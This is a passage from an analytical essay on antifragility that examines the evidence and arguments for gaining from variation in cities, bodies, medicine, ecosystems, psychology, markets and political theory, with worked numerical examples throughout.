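Ghoroghi then distinguishes the conditional claim that variation helps as long as every shock stays within the range from the unconditional claim that variation helps overall. The unconditional claim holds only if the gains inside the range outweigh the expected losses beyond it.

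Suppose a city lets shocks vary more. It gains 2 million dollars in every year when they stay within the range, but takes on a small chance of a larger shock that costs 100 million. The city gains about 1 million a year on average if that chance is 1 percent a year, but loses about 1 million if it is 3 percent. Fifty years of records may not be enough to tell which chance the city faces, because the larger shock has about a 61 percent chance of not occurring in fifty years if the annual risk is 1 percent, and about a 22 percent chance if it is 3 percent.

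So the curvature test can support only the conditional claim without a forecast of rare events. To say that a city should welcome more variation, someone must either forecast those events or limit the harm they can do. An option's contract limits the buyer's loss, so she can work out the most she can lose without knowing the odds of a crash.

Ghoroghi also doubts that a fixed set of rules can make a city's response convex. In a power shortage, a sensible rule cuts off the least valuable uses first, perhaps advertising signs, then offices. As the shortage grows, the rule has to cut more valuable uses, so each further cut does more harm. Convexity would have to come from learning. In a moderate shortage, the city can learn which firms can easily do without power for an hour, and then make lasting changes to its contracts and reserves. If so, a city would gain from variation only if it also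 grew stronger, though in general a system can have either property without the other. Ghoroghi presents this as a question for research, and nobody has yet measured such a response curve for a whole city.

### What a claim about a city must specify

Claims about cities are usually much looser. *Post crisis Strategies* (2025) describes a "transformative rebound", characteristic of antifragile systems, in which some cities go beyond recovery by rethinking their priorities and adopting structural innovations. Like any claim of antifragility, this one needs a stated class of shock, range of sizes, outcome and level. To check it against a real city, a researcher would also need to know:

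- the unit in which the outcome is measured
- who within the city gains and who loses
- whether the city is supposed to gain from variation, to grow stronger or only to be better off afterwards, and what it is being compared with
- the period covered, and whether losses in one year reduce what the city can do in the next
- the rules in force, such as insurance and compensation, and how people are likely to respond to them
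- what happens beyond the range, and what limits the loss there.

A claim that specifies all of this is narrow. One example might be that, over thirty years and under the present insurance rules, a port's households and firms lose less in total, in inflation-adjusted dollars, when yearly flood peaks vary between zero and two metres than when every peak is one metre. The claim would also include the conditions that tenants near the harbour bear most of the losses, that repairs come out of each year's budget without driving firms away, and that a barrier keeps out floods between two and four metres. Researchers could test this claim, and a council could decide whether the arrangement was worth having.

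## Strengthening after stress in bodies, ecosystems and people

Strengthening after stress is easiest to study in bodies, because researchers can stress a muscle or a yeast culture, wait, and stress it again. The evidence is weaker for ecosystems and people's minds, where researchers can rarely control the amount of stress and may disagree about what counts as a gain.

### Repair that overshoots

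Strengthening is usually explained by *overcompensation*. A stressor does some damage, and the body's repair leaves it with more capacity than it had before. In *Antifragile*, Taleb treats this extra capacity as a kind of insurance, since it prepares the body for a somewhat larger load than the one it met. The extra capacity takes energy to maintain, so it fades without further loads.

The timing of the next load therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose a lifter can lift 100 kilograms. A hard session lowers that to 90, repair raises it to 102 by the third day, and by the tenth day it has drifted back to 100. If she trains every third day and each session has the same effect, she can lift 104 after the second round of repair and 106 after the third. If she trains every day, each session begins before her body has repaired itself, and she drops to 80 and then 70. If she trains every ten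 days, she stays at 100. These figures are invented, and real gains shrink as a lifter nears her limit, but the example shows how the same kind of session can make a person stronger, make her weaker or leave her unchanged, depending on how often she trains.

Physiologists have thoroughly measured how muscle adapts to *eccentric* exercise, in which it lengthens while contracting, as when someone slowly lowers a heavy weight. This exercise injures muscle that isn't used to it, causing soreness and a prolonged loss of strength. When the same person repeats the exercise, she loses less strength and recovers faster. The review *Eccentric Muscle Contractions* calls the evidence for this "repeated-bout effect" unequivocal and says the protection seems more complete after several sessions. The protection appears within a week and can last at least six months, according to *The Contralateral Repeated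 Bout Effect of Elbow Flexors Is Not Observed*.

This is the retest needed to show strengthening. But the gain can be narrow. The second paper's title indicates that mild damage to one arm gave young women no protection in the other.

Bone also adapts to load, and the pattern of loading matters. In a 1984 experiment, Lanyon and Rubin shielded a wing bone in turkeys from normal use. Bones under no load or a constant load lost material. Bones that were loaded repeatedly for a short time each day gained material, although they spent far less time under load than the constantly loaded bones. Uneven loading can therefore be better for bone than steady loading, and it works by changing the bone itself.

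### Hormesis and its dose curve

Toxicologists call a related pattern *hormesis*, in which a low dose of something stimulates an organism and a high dose inhibits it. The term dates from 1943, when Chester Southam and John Ehrlich at the University of Idaho reported that weak extracts of red cedar sped up the metabolism of fungi. *Osteoporosis and alzheimer pathology*, a review of stress responses in ageing, notes that Hugo Schulz had earlier found the same effect with disinfectants.

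As the dose increases, a hormetic response rises from the level of an untreated organism to a peak, then falls back past that level, where benefit turns to harm. *Hormesis*, a history of the concept that draws on more than ten thousand dose responses, puts most peaks only 30 to 60 percent above the untreated level. According to another review with the same main title, the best dose is usually 10 to 20 times lower than the dose at which harm begins. If harm starts at 100 milligrams, the best dose would be about 5 to 10 milligrams.

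Hormesis does not show a gain from variation, though it is often cited as proof of antifragility. Suppose a culture grows by 100 units without treatment, and by 120, 140 and 130 units at doses of 3, 7 and 11 milligrams. Alternating between 3 and 11 milligrams gives average growth of 125 units, less than the 140 from a steady 7. A smooth dose-response curve is concave around its peak, so small variations around the best dose reduce average growth.

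Not every hormetic response involves strengthening, because sometimes the substance stimulates the organism directly, without any damage or repair. A clearer case of strengthening is an experiment, cited by Taleb and West, in which bacteria deprived of glucose or nitrogen became more resistant to a different stressor, high levels of hydrogen peroxide.

In overcompensation, harm comes first, so the measured effect depends on when the measurement is made. Suppose a plant normally grows 10 millimetres a day. A weedkiller slows it to 8 for four days, and then repair speeds it up to 12 for two days. On the fifth day the plant grows 20 percent more than normal, but over all six days it grows 56 millimetres instead of 60. The toxicologist Paul Mushak raises this problem in *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships*, arguing that nobody has shown the initial disturbance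 to be harmless. He also considers many of the proposed mechanisms speculative.

Researchers also disagree about how common hormesis is. Its advocates describe it as very general. In *Hormesis*, a reply to one of them, Mushak (2010) re-examined 668 dose responses that the advocates had selected as candidates. He counted 245 with a hormetic character, but only 74 of these, or 11 percent of all the candidates, were based on the usual test of statistical significance. Some of the others may be real, since a rise of 30 percent is hard to detect in a small experiment.

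A lot of money depends on the answer, because industry could use hormesis to argue for looser limits on pollution. *The Hormesis Concept* points out that a few scientists have published a very large share of the research and that some of them have received money from polluting industries. *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* (Thayer, Melnick and colleagues, 2005) objects that researchers often call a curve hormetic without knowing what mechanism produced it. Stimulation is also not always beneficial, since faster growth is good in a crop but may be the start of a tumour in a person's cells.

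Taleb and West move rather quickly from a curved response to a beneficial one. They cite an experiment on human cells in which DNA breaks clustered together at repair centres, and suggest that low-level radiation may provoke a protective overreaction. But the experimenters concluded only that the risk from radiation may not be proportional to the dose. A risk can rise more slowly at low doses than at high ones and still be above zero at every dose.

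### Uneven doses and uneven breaths

Taleb and West's main argument about medicine concerns the shape of the response, not repair. They argue that any smooth response that starts from a floor must be convex at first, like the S-shaped drug curve described earlier. In that part of the curve, 120 percent of a dose followed by 80 percent works better than the full dose twice, and 140 and 60 percent work better still. Their argument holds for responses that leave the floor gradually, but not for the dry field described earlier, which grows nothing without rain and whose response is concave throughout.

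Artificial ventilation is a good test of the argument, because researchers have measured both the curve and the effects on patients. A conventional ventilator delivers identical breaths, whereas natural breaths vary. Graham, Haberman and colleagues (2005), in *Mathematical modelling to centre low tidal volumes following acute lung injury*, measured how much air entered the injured lungs of pigs at different pressures and fitted an S-shaped curve to each animal:

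volume = a + b/(1 + e^(−(P − c)/d)).

Here P is the pressure in centimetres of water. With volume in millilitres, the values for one 25-kilogram pig are a = −23.3, b = 1,319.6, c = 24.5 and d = 6.2. The curve is convex at pressures below c and concave above it. The table applies the formula to pairs of breaths.

| Pressures of the two breaths | Volumes (mL) | Average volume (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 244 and 244 | 244 |
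| 11 and 21 | 111 and 455 | 283 |
| 33 and 33 | 1,029 and 1,029 | 1,029 |
| 28 and 38 | 818 and 1,162 | 990 |

At low pressures, breaths that vary in pressure bring in 16 percent more air than even breaths with the same average pressure. At high pressures, which would be unsafe anyway, they bring in less. In *Variable ventilation and Jensen's inequality*, Mutch, Graham and colleagues (2016) therefore expect variation to help where the curve of air volume against pressure is convex and to do harm where it is concave.

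Graham and colleagues measured the curve but derived the advantage of uneven breaths from Jensen's inequality. Their experiment could not test that advantage, because both groups of pigs received varied breaths. The groups differed only in the volume around which the breaths varied, and their lung function did not differ significantly over five hours.

*Periodic Fluctuation of Tidal Volumes Further Improves Variable Ventilation* lists many experiments on animals with injured lungs in which uneven breaths, compared with even ones, improved gas exchange or reduced damage from the ventilator. Boker, Haberman and colleagues (2004) found a similar benefit in people in *Variable ventilation improves perioperative lung function in patients undergoing abdominal aortic aneurysmectomy*. They randomly assigned 41 surgical patients to even or uneven breaths, with the same total volume of air per minute.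 The patients with uneven breaths had more oxygen and less carbon dioxide in their blood, and their ventilators reached lower peak pressures on average. The lower pressure fits the theory, because if uneven pressures bring in more air on average, uneven breaths should need less pressure to bring in the same amount.

But later trials found no benefit. In a randomised trial of fifty patients having open abdominal surgery, those given uneven breaths had almost the same lung capacity the next day as those given even ones, and about as many complications.

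Ball, Sutherasan and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Different Levels of Variability and Pressure Support Ventilation*, studied 20 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Each patient received 45-minute periods of ventilation with no, moderate and high variation, in random order. The median oxygenation scores were 209, 214 and 210, differences that chance could easily explain. With high variation, the ventilator was also mistimed with the patient's breathing more often, in a median of 5.1 percent of breaths compared with 1.6 percent.

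These patients were partly breathing for themselves, and 45 minutes may have been too short. Taleb and West suggest that occasional high pressures help by reopening collapsed air sacs. If so, the high pressures would change the curve as well as exploit its shape. A convex curve for air volume does not guarantee better oxygenation, let alone better survival.

Another difficulty is that tumours can adapt to cancer drugs. Sontag warns that resistant groups of cells complicate any comparison of pulsed and steady doses. *Optimal dosing of anti-cancer treatment under drug-induced plasticity* (2024) models cells that become drug-tolerant more often as the dose rises. In its model of one colorectal cancer cell line, steadily rising doses shrank the tumour more over ten days than constant doses with the same average, as they had in the laboratory. But a constant dose about a fifth as large did about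 as well as the rising doses, because it made fewer cells tolerant. Over a long enough period, a low constant dose was best, which a comparison limited to schedules with the same average dose would have missed.

Taleb and West's argument about diet is more speculative. Researchers who studied the traditional Cretan diet looked at what people ate, but Taleb and West point out that the Orthodox Church prescribes around two hundred days of vegan fasting a year, so Cretans may also have benefited from eating meat unevenly. The idea is worth testing, but this example can't show whether the timing made a difference, because the fasts may also have reduced the total amount of meat people ate.

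### Whether an ecosystem has a goal

In *Ecosystem antifragility*, Equihua Zamora et al. (2020) call an ecosystem antifragile if it benefits from variation in its environment. They suspect that ecosystems achieve this by balancing opposites, such as strong and weak links between species. They compare this to Taleb's "barbell" strategy of putting most of one's money in very safe investments and the rest in very risky ones.

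In their own case study, Equihua Zamora et al. tested recovery in a ponderosa pine forest in Oregon that was severely burned by a wildfire in 2002. They used satellite images to track how green the forest was, and calculated the Fisher information of that record, a statistic that is high when a system changes little or in an orderly way. The Fisher information returned to its earlier level after about 18 months but the greenness did not, and neither measure showed a gain.

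Equihua Zamora et al. suggest measuring antifragility itself by checking whether some variables have a long tail of high values. The idea comes from medicine. In healthy people, blood pressure stays close to its average while heart rate has such a tail, because the heart absorbs disturbances that would otherwise affect blood pressure. In people with long-standing diabetes, heart rate loses its tail and blood pressure develops a tail of low values. Equihua Zamora et al. acknowledge that matching pairs of variables may be hard to identify in an ecosystem, and that a long tail may have other causes.

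They also recommend a measure that Pineda, Kim and Gershenson (2018) developed for Boolean networks in *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction*. These networks are simple models, often of genes, in which each node is on or off and switches according to a fixed rule that depends on a few other nodes. Pineda and colleagues disturbed the networks by flipping randomly chosen nodes at regular intervals, then compared each run with an undisturbed run from the same starting point.

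The measure depends on *satisfaction*, or how far the nodes have achieved their goal. Pineda and colleagues write that they chose this goal arbitrarily. It is a balance between change and regularity, which they call complexity:

C = 4E(1 − E).

E measures how unpredictable the nodes are on average. It is 0 if none of them ever changes and 1 if each is on half the time. C is 0 at both extremes and reaches its maximum of 1 when E is 0.5. The fragility score is

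φ = −(C with flips − C without flips) × Δx,

where Δx is the share of nodes flipped per time step. If flipping 20 of 100 nodes at every step raises C from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is −0.4 × 0.2 = −0.08. A negative score means that the network is antifragile.

Pineda and colleagues simulated 50 random networks of 100 nodes for each number of inputs per node. Networks with one input per node, which change little by themselves, were the most antifragile. Those with two inputs were antifragile to small disturbances but became fragile when more than about 20 nodes flipped at every step. Networks with three or more inputs, which behave chaotically, were robust or fragile.

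They also tested models of seven biological systems. When the flips came at every step, four were antifragile, including models of immune cells and of the gut microbiome. The model of cell division in the plant *Arabidopsis* was fragile, and the other two were robust or fragile, depending on the number of flips. The paper's summary calls all seven antifragile because each was antifragile at some combination of number and frequency of flips.

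The measure favours networks that changed little before they were disturbed. If no node ever changes, C is 0, and flips that raise E to 0.2 raise C to 0.64. If E is already 0.5, flips can only lower C. A row of unconnected light switches would count as antifragile, because occasionally flipping one would raise the row's complexity. The measure does not capture whether a cell divides correctly or an immune cell recognises a virus. The networks also don't grow stronger, because their wiring and rules stay the same throughout.

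A different measure of satisfaction could fix the first problem, but someone would have to choose it. *Antifragility Predicts the Robustness and Evolvability of Biological Networks* (2020), which uses the same measure, accepts that the goal can depend on the system and the observer.

The choice is fairly easy for an organ. Biologists can call pumping blood the heart's function because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Ecosystems do not reproduce in that way, so their function is much harder to identify. After a forest fire, some woodpeckers flourish on the beetles in dead trees, while animals that nest in old living trees lose their homes. Equihua Zamora et al. note that there are at least 800 definitions of a forest, and that an economist, a forester and a farmer may each prefer a different one. They refer to "optimal" operating points for ecosystems but add that these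 shift as conditions change. If a fire moves the optimum, a researcher has to decide whether to score the forest against the old one or the new one.

People therefore choose the outcome to measure in any such claim, for example the number of native species or the amount of carbon in the soil. An increase in that measure is a gain in something people value, but it may not be a gain for the ecosystem.

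### Adversity and growth in people

In *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), the lawyer Greg Lukianoff and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt apply Taleb's word "antifragile" to children. They argue that children need challenges to develop, and that adults who shield them from risk and offence make them more fragile. One of their main analogies is a trial in which researchers randomly assigned infants at high risk of peanut allergy either to eat peanut products regularly or to avoid them. By age five, about 17 percent of those who had avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with about 3 percent of those who had eaten them.

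The trial is excellent evidence for feeding peanuts to infants, because it shows a gain and random assignment means that the peanuts caused it. But it can't show that a child's mind responds to an insult or a failed exam as the immune system responds to peanuts. Lukianoff and Haidt also write mainly about everyday challenges, such as unsupervised play and disagreement, whereas most of the psychological research concerns bereavement, violence and disaster. That research can test whether adversity in general strengthens people, but it has little bearing on how closely parents should supervise play.

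The best-known evidence that some adversity helps comes from Mark Seery and colleagues (2010), who followed a national sample of 2,398 Americans over several years and asked about adverse events in their lives. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*, a paper on trauma and memory, summarises their finding that people with a moderate amount of adversity reported less distress, fewer post-traumatic stress symptoms and more satisfaction with life than people with a great deal or none. Past adversity also predicted greater resilience to new traumas.

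The pattern looks like a hormetic curve, but it comes from comparing different people, and the researchers had no measurements from before most of the events. People who report no adversity may be unusual in other ways. For example, they may have had few close relationships and so few people to lose. The study also left out anyone whose troubles had killed them or made them too ill to take part. Its results are consistent with the idea that moderate adversity strengthens people, but they do not establish that it does.

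In a 2013 follow-up, Seery and colleagues exposed all participants to the same stressors. People with moderate past adversity reported less pain when exposed to cold, and their hearts and blood vessels showed less of a threat response during a stressful intelligence test. This design is closer to the retest that muscle researchers use. But nobody had tested these people before their adversity, so they may always have coped better.

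Other studies, which also compare different people, have found only harm. *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age* used data from the Helsinki Birth Cohort Study, in which 27 percent of participants reported no childhood adversity and 48 percent reported more than one. The more adversities participants reported, the less resilient they were in old age, and depressive symptoms in late middle age explained the link. Everyone in the study had survived into old age, so it may have missed some of the people early hardship harmed most. The overall trend could still hide a small benefit from a single adversity. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* likewise found that people who had experienced more adverse events had a higher risk of depressive symptoms and were less satisfied with life.

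Trauma survivors often say they have grown. Psychologists call this *post-traumatic growth*, and usually measure it by asking people how much the trauma has changed them for the better, for example in their relationships or their appreciation of life. To answer accurately, people have to remember what they were like before, compare that with how they are now, and work out how much of the difference the trauma caused.

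In 2009 Patricia Frazier and colleagues compared people's reports of growth after trauma with measured changes. Undergraduates completed questionnaires about the areas in which people usually report growth, then completed them again eight weeks later. In between, 122 of them experienced a traumatic event, which gave the researchers scores from before and after it. The growth these students perceived was mostly unrelated to the change in their scores. Students who perceived more growth tended to have become more distressed, while those whose scores improved tended to have become less distressed. Eight weeks is a short time, and some kinds of growth may take years. But the study gives good reason to treat the usual growth questionnaire as a record of what survivors believe about themselves, which may help them cope, rather than as a measure of actual growth.

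Judith Mangelsdorf and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by pooling 122 longitudinal studies, which had measured people repeatedly instead of asking them how they had changed. The studies covered happy events as well as traumatic ones. Self-esteem, relationships and people's sense of mastery over their lives tended to improve after both, but the sense of meaning and spirituality did not. The researchers found no general evidence that bad events produce more growth than good ones.

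People did score higher later, but in most of the studies that had a control group, those who had been through the event did not change significantly more than those who hadn't. Self-esteem, for example, tends to rise through much of adult life anyway, so an increase after a trauma may not have been caused by it.

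## Gains for the whole when its parts fail

A group can come out of a shock stronger even if none of its members does. Suppose ten bacteria in a culture of a million happen to be resistant to an antibiotic. A dose kills all the others, and the ten survivors multiply without becoming any more resistant themselves. After seventeen doublings they have more than a million descendants, and the same dose now kills almost none of them. The population meets the test for strengthening because it survives the second dose better than the first.

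In *selection*, the parts of a system vary, the worst fail, and copies of the better ones replace them. This is easy to confuse with the strengthening that happens inside a body, as Taleb points out about the saying that what doesn't kill us makes us stronger. The survivors of an ordeal may have been the strongest beforehand. The group's average strength rises because the weaker members died, and the survivors may be worse off than before.

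Taleb notes that randomness plays two roles in evolution. Random mutations make organisms differ, and random changes in their surroundings affect which differences help. But a group gains only if some of its members survive. If one bacterium in 100,000 is resistant to an antibiotic, a colony of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing no resistant bacteria, in which case a single dose wipes it out.

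### The best of ten restaurants

Taleb (2012) applied the idea to business in *Learning to Love Volatility*, a *Wall Street Journal* article adapted from his book. His main example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, is the restaurant trade. He argues that the quality of your next meal depends on how often restaurants fail, and that without those failures you would be eating Soviet-style cafeteria food. The writer Derek Sivers, in his notes on the book, records the converse, that the trade as a whole would be weak if each restaurant were robust enough never to fail.

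The Soviet comparison is not much of a test, since the state also set the cafeterias' prices and controlled their supplies. But simple arithmetic shows how a diner could benefit from variety. Suppose a town has ten restaurants whose quality scores are independent draws from a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected score of the best one is

50 + 5 × ∫ 10x φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 50 + 5 × 1.54 = 57.7.

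Here φ is the density of the standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that one draw from it falls below x. The formula multiplies each possible score x by the chance that one of the ten restaurants gets it and the other nine score lower. The curve is symmetrical, so the worst restaurant is as far below the average as the best is above it.

| Standard deviation | Expected worst | Average | Expected best |
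|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.3 | 50 | 57.7 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 50 | 65.4 |

Doubling the spread puts the best restaurant twice as far above the average and the worst twice as far below it, while the average stays at 50. Variety matters more here than the number of restaurants, because a town with a hundred restaurants and the original spread would have an expected best of only 62.5.

A diner who can find the best restaurant is in much the same position as an option holder. The holder receives the larger of x − 10 and zero, and the diner gets the best of ten restaurants. The maximum is a convex function, so spreading out the alternatives raises the average result. Astral Codex Ten asked whether options, evolution and exercise share anything that justifies putting them in one category. Options and evolution do, because both keep the best of several outcomes. Exercise works differently because it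 doesn't involve selecting from a set of alternatives.

### From variety to improvement

So far, only the fussy diner has gained from variety. If the worst restaurant closes and nothing replaces it, the average of the remaining nine is about 50.9, but their food is no better and the town has one fewer place to eat. If it reopens as an exact copy of the best, other diners gain from variety too, because the average of all ten rises to 51.5, or to 53.1 with the wider spread.

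After nine such replacements, however, the town would have ten identical restaurants, all scoring 57.7, with nothing better to copy. A change in taste could then close all ten at once. New entrants keep the process going because some of them try something different.

The results also have to reflect something that others can copy. Suppose real quality still has a standard deviation of 5, but luck, such as roadworks outside the door, doubles the standard deviation of the restaurants' results to 10. The restaurant with the best results now has an expected real quality of only 53.8 because much of its lead was luck, so anyone copying it would learn less than in the calmer town. Extra variation in outcomes can therefore make selection work worse if it has nothing to do with quality.

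Selection favours the traits that help something survive, which may not be the traits we want to improve. If high rents close more restaurants than bad cooking does, the surviving restaurants will be the ones that can pay the rent, perhaps by selling expensive drinks.

Finally, failures have to stay local. Replacing the worst restaurant with a copy of the best adds about 15 points to the town's total. But if the old restaurant's closure also bankrupts a fish supplier and takes 2 points from each of the other nine restaurants, the 18-point loss outweighs the gain.

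Taleb makes the same contrast between airlines and banks. A plane crash leads to an investigation that makes later flights safer, but a bank failure weakens other banks. He blames debt, because when one heavily indebted firm defaults, frightened lenders stop renewing other firms' loans. Technology companies had raised more of their money by selling shares. In his view, this is why their collapse in 2000 did not spread to the wider economy and even strengthened their own industry. The United States did have a recession in 2001, though it was much milder than the one that began with the banks a few years later.

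The airline example also shows that the parts that fail can be procedures rather than companies. Investigators share what they learn, so every airline can drop a dangerous procedure without any airline going bankrupt. Similarly, a restaurant can drop its least popular dish every month and get some of the benefit of selection without anyone losing a job.

### Failed founders and protected bankers

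When companies fail, the people who lose are often not the people who gain. In his Stanford lecture, Taleb pointed out that an entrepreneur can't make twenty attempts in a lifetime, while a society benefits from having many people try. Suppose each new venture costs its founder 100,000 dollars and has a 5 percent chance of returning 3 million. A thousand founders spend 100 million dollars and can expect 50 successes worth 150 million. The society is almost certain to gain more than it spends, but about 950 founders lose their money, and most will never get enough further attempts to make it back.

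Taleb compared these founders to soldiers who die in battle for the sake of the system. He had called for a National Entrepreneur Day to thank them, and he complained that governments bail out rotten corporations instead of entrepreneurs. In his *Journal* article, he likewise preferred bailing out people to bailing out firms, and favoured a safety net that helps people take business risks. The safety net would be more useful than a day of thanks because it would let a bad restaurant close without ruining its owner.

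Taleb is much harder on people who take risks with other people's money. His book's chief ethical rule is "Thou shalt not have antifragility at the expense of the fragility of others." He approves of limited liability when it supports trial and error but not when it lets bankers keep their bonuses and leave taxpayers with the losses.

Limited liability can let a company's owners gain from variation at its lenders' expense, even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company owes its lenders 80 million dollars and has assets worth 100 million, so its owners' share is worth 20 million. The managers then take a gamble that leaves the assets at either 50 or 150 million with equal chances. In the bad case the owners get nothing and the lenders get 50 million. In the good case the owners get 70 million and the lenders get their 80 million. On average the owners now have 35 million, a gain of 15, and the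 lenders have 65 million, a loss of 15. The company's average value is still 100 million, so the owners' gain comes entirely from the lenders, or from taxpayers if a government has guaranteed the loans.

Lenders who foresee such risks will charge more interest, but the risks are often hard to see. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that anyone whose actions could harm others should be exposed to some of the harm. They want this exposure to remove reckless people as well as deter them. A reckless driver shares the danger of the road and eventually leaves it, whereas a manager who keeps past bonuses after a disaster can cause another. By their figures, American shareholders lost up to $2 trillion between 2000 and 2010 compared with holding cash, while corporate managers received more than $400 billion in pay.

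The filter matters because selection by recent results can favour the wrong people. Imagine a fund that each year has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 million dollars and a 10 percent chance of losing 150 million. It loses an average of 6 million a year. But it has a 59 percent chance of getting through any five years without a loss, and during that time it will look better than a sound fund that gains 3 million every year. Investors who copy the fund with the best recent results will usually copy its hidden risk too. A manager who had to share the loss would have a reason to avoid the strategy, and one who misjudged it would eventually go broke and leave the business.

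But Taleb's rule is hard to reconcile with his praise of restaurants. The owner chose the risk and would have kept the profits, but the dishwasher who loses a job chose much less and would have gained little. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the process that is supposed to produce good restaurants. In *Fragile Reasoning in Nassim Taleb’s “Antifragile”*, the essayist G. Stolyarov objects that Taleb treats most antifragility as desirable and applies his exception for gains that harm others only in a limited context, such as intellectuals who face no consequences for bad predictions. To apply the rule consistently, Taleb would have to say how much harm to bystanders is acceptable and who should compensate them.

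### Kolers's objection

Unlike a founder who decides to take a risk, citizens have little choice about the state they live in. The philosopher Avery Kolers (2016), in *Resilience as a Political Ideal*, argues that liberals should treat resilience as a necessary condition of a just and legitimate state. Kolers uses "resilience" to mean the ability of prosperous democracies to withstand environmental disasters, infrastructure failures and economic collapse. Kolers does not give antifragility the same status, for two reasons that Blečić and Cecchini quote. The first is that citizens' affairs can't all be antifragile, because some people's antifragility often depends on exploiting other people's fragility. The second is that the state can't be antifragile itself, because part of its job is to absorb some of its citizens' fragility. Kolers concludes that antifragility is illiberal as an aim of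 the state.

The first reason is true of only some gains. A financial option needs a seller who loses when the buyer wins, and a member of Taleb's audience at Stanford asked him who would sell all these options if everybody wanted them. Taleb replied that outside finance nobody has to sell them, because people don't buy trial and error from anyone. A cook who tries ten sauces and keeps the best has exploited nobody. So the first reason shows only that some people's antifragility harms others, which doesn't rule out antifragility for everyone.

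The second reason depends on which meaning of antifragility Kolers has in mind. A state that compensates flood victims has promised to pay more when floods are worse, much as an option seller has, so it is unlikely to gain from more variable floods. But it can still grow stronger while absorbing its citizens' losses, because officials learn from each round of claims where not to allow basements, and a later flood of the same size may cost less.

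Kolers has a stronger argument about what such an aim might tempt a government to do. If an economy improves because weak businesses fail, a government that wants the improvement has a reason to leave people exposed, and perhaps to expose them more. The people who fail are then a means to other people's gain. Blečić and Cecchini accept this. They point out that a species adapts because individual organisms die, and that industries improve because firms fail, a process the economist Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction". But some parts of a society are human beings, and the state can't dispose of them for the sake of what Blečić and Cecchini mockingly call "the greatest antifragility for the greatest number".

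### The capability reply

Blečić and Cecchini think antifragility is still usable as a political aim. They begin their reply by asking "antifragility of what to what?", a question they adapt from resilience research. They note that Kolers defends only the resilience of reasonably just societies, since nobody should want a tyranny to be resilient. They think supporters of antifragility can be just as selective about which systems should gain, from which disturbances, and at what level.

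The philosopher John Rawls puts equal basic liberties ahead of economic benefits in his theory of justice. A government that follows his theory can't take away one person's freedom of speech to make others richer, or even to help the poor. Blečić and Cecchini take this as evidence that political theory can already deal with gains at one level that cause harm at another.

They then measure gains in *capabilities*, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what people are really able to do and be. A woman who may legally take a job across town lacks the capability if no bus goes there. They combine these ideas in two principles. The first protects classical individual rights, which should be robust or resilient, and individual capabilities, which should grow. The second lets a government pursue antifragility for the whole system only in ways compatible with the first.

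Suppose a council wants to put the stalls in its market hall on short leases, so that weak stalls close sooner and newcomers get a chance to trade. It would first specify that it wants the hall's trade to gain from changes in customers' tastes, not from floods, for instance. It would have to respect the traders' contracts and their right to fair notice. Besides the hall's takings, it would then consider whether traders who leave can earn a living elsewhere and whether poorer residents can still buy cheap food nearby. If short leases would seriously damage those traders' livelihoods or residents' access to cheap food, the council would have to change or drop the plan.

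Capabilities suit this purpose because a real choice can make a person gain from variation. Suppose a cook can also drive a van, and each job independently pays either 80 or 120 dollars a day, with equal chances. If she can switch freely, she earns 120 on three days out of four, for an average of 110. A cook who can't drive averages 100. If the two wages were 60 and 140 instead, the cook who can drive would average 120. This supports Blečić and Cecchini's claim that extending capabilities can make individuals more antifragile along with the city. But both jobs pay badly on one day in four, and wider swings make those days worse, so she would still need savings or insurance.

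This reply refutes the claim that every form of antifragility is illiberal. A government that follows both principles may not ruin some citizens to benefit the rest. But the reply also concedes a good deal, because all the protection comes from the rights and capabilities. The same limits would make economic growth or military strength an acceptable aim. Blečić and Cecchini more or less acknowledge this when they call antifragility a partial goal and separate the question of what makes a city antifragile from the question of what is just. Kolers's contrast with resilience also still holds, since Kolers argues that a just state *must* be resilient and the reply shows only that it *may* seek antifragility.

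The harder problem is how firmly the first principle takes priority. Blečić and Cecchini admit that capabilities are less universal than basic rights and may conflict. They leave it to public debate to decide which capabilities matter most and, if necessary, how to weigh them against the system's antifragility. If voters can trade a minority's capabilities for a livelier city, Kolers's objection applies again. Suppose most residents prefer the livelier market hall, but a few elderly ones lose the only food shop they can reach on foot. The two principles protect those residents only if the council doesn't let the majority override their access to food, and Blečić and Cecchini don't list which capabilities should have that protection.

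### Whether capital gains from the crises it causes

Some Marxian critics accept that ecosystems may be resilient, but argue that the accumulation of capital is antifragile, because the social and ecological crises it causes open up new opportunities for growth. A drought made worse by industrial emissions, for example, can create a market for crop insurance and irrigation equipment and force small farmers to sell their land cheaply. Calling both the ecosystem and the economy "resilient" hides the possibility that the economy profits from damage to the ecosystem. The critics conclude that people could end capital, but only deliberately, since its own crises won't do so.

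Marxists have also criticised resilience. *A social theory of resilience* argues that talk of resilience treats vulnerability as a fact of life and serves capital and the state better than it serves vulnerable people. Kolers largely agrees with the Marxist critics about who bears the harm, but argues that criticism of this kind should target antifragility rather than resilience. On this view, free-market policies work by making individuals and nature absorb the fragility of capitalism.

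Some businesses do profit from disasters. Duffield (2017), in *Capitalism and Liberal Zombification*, notes that many studies have found winners as well as losers, and cites the journalist Naomi Klein's account of "disaster capitalism", in which emergencies weaken local resistance to free-market policies. But these profits don't show that capital as a whole gains. Suppose a hurricane costs hotel owners and insurers 100 million dollars, while builders and land buyers make 35 million. Capital as a whole has lost 65 million, and the residents who sold their land cheaply have lost as well. To show that capital as a whole gains from crises, researchers would have to include ruined businesses and compare total profits over many years with what they would have been in calmer conditions.

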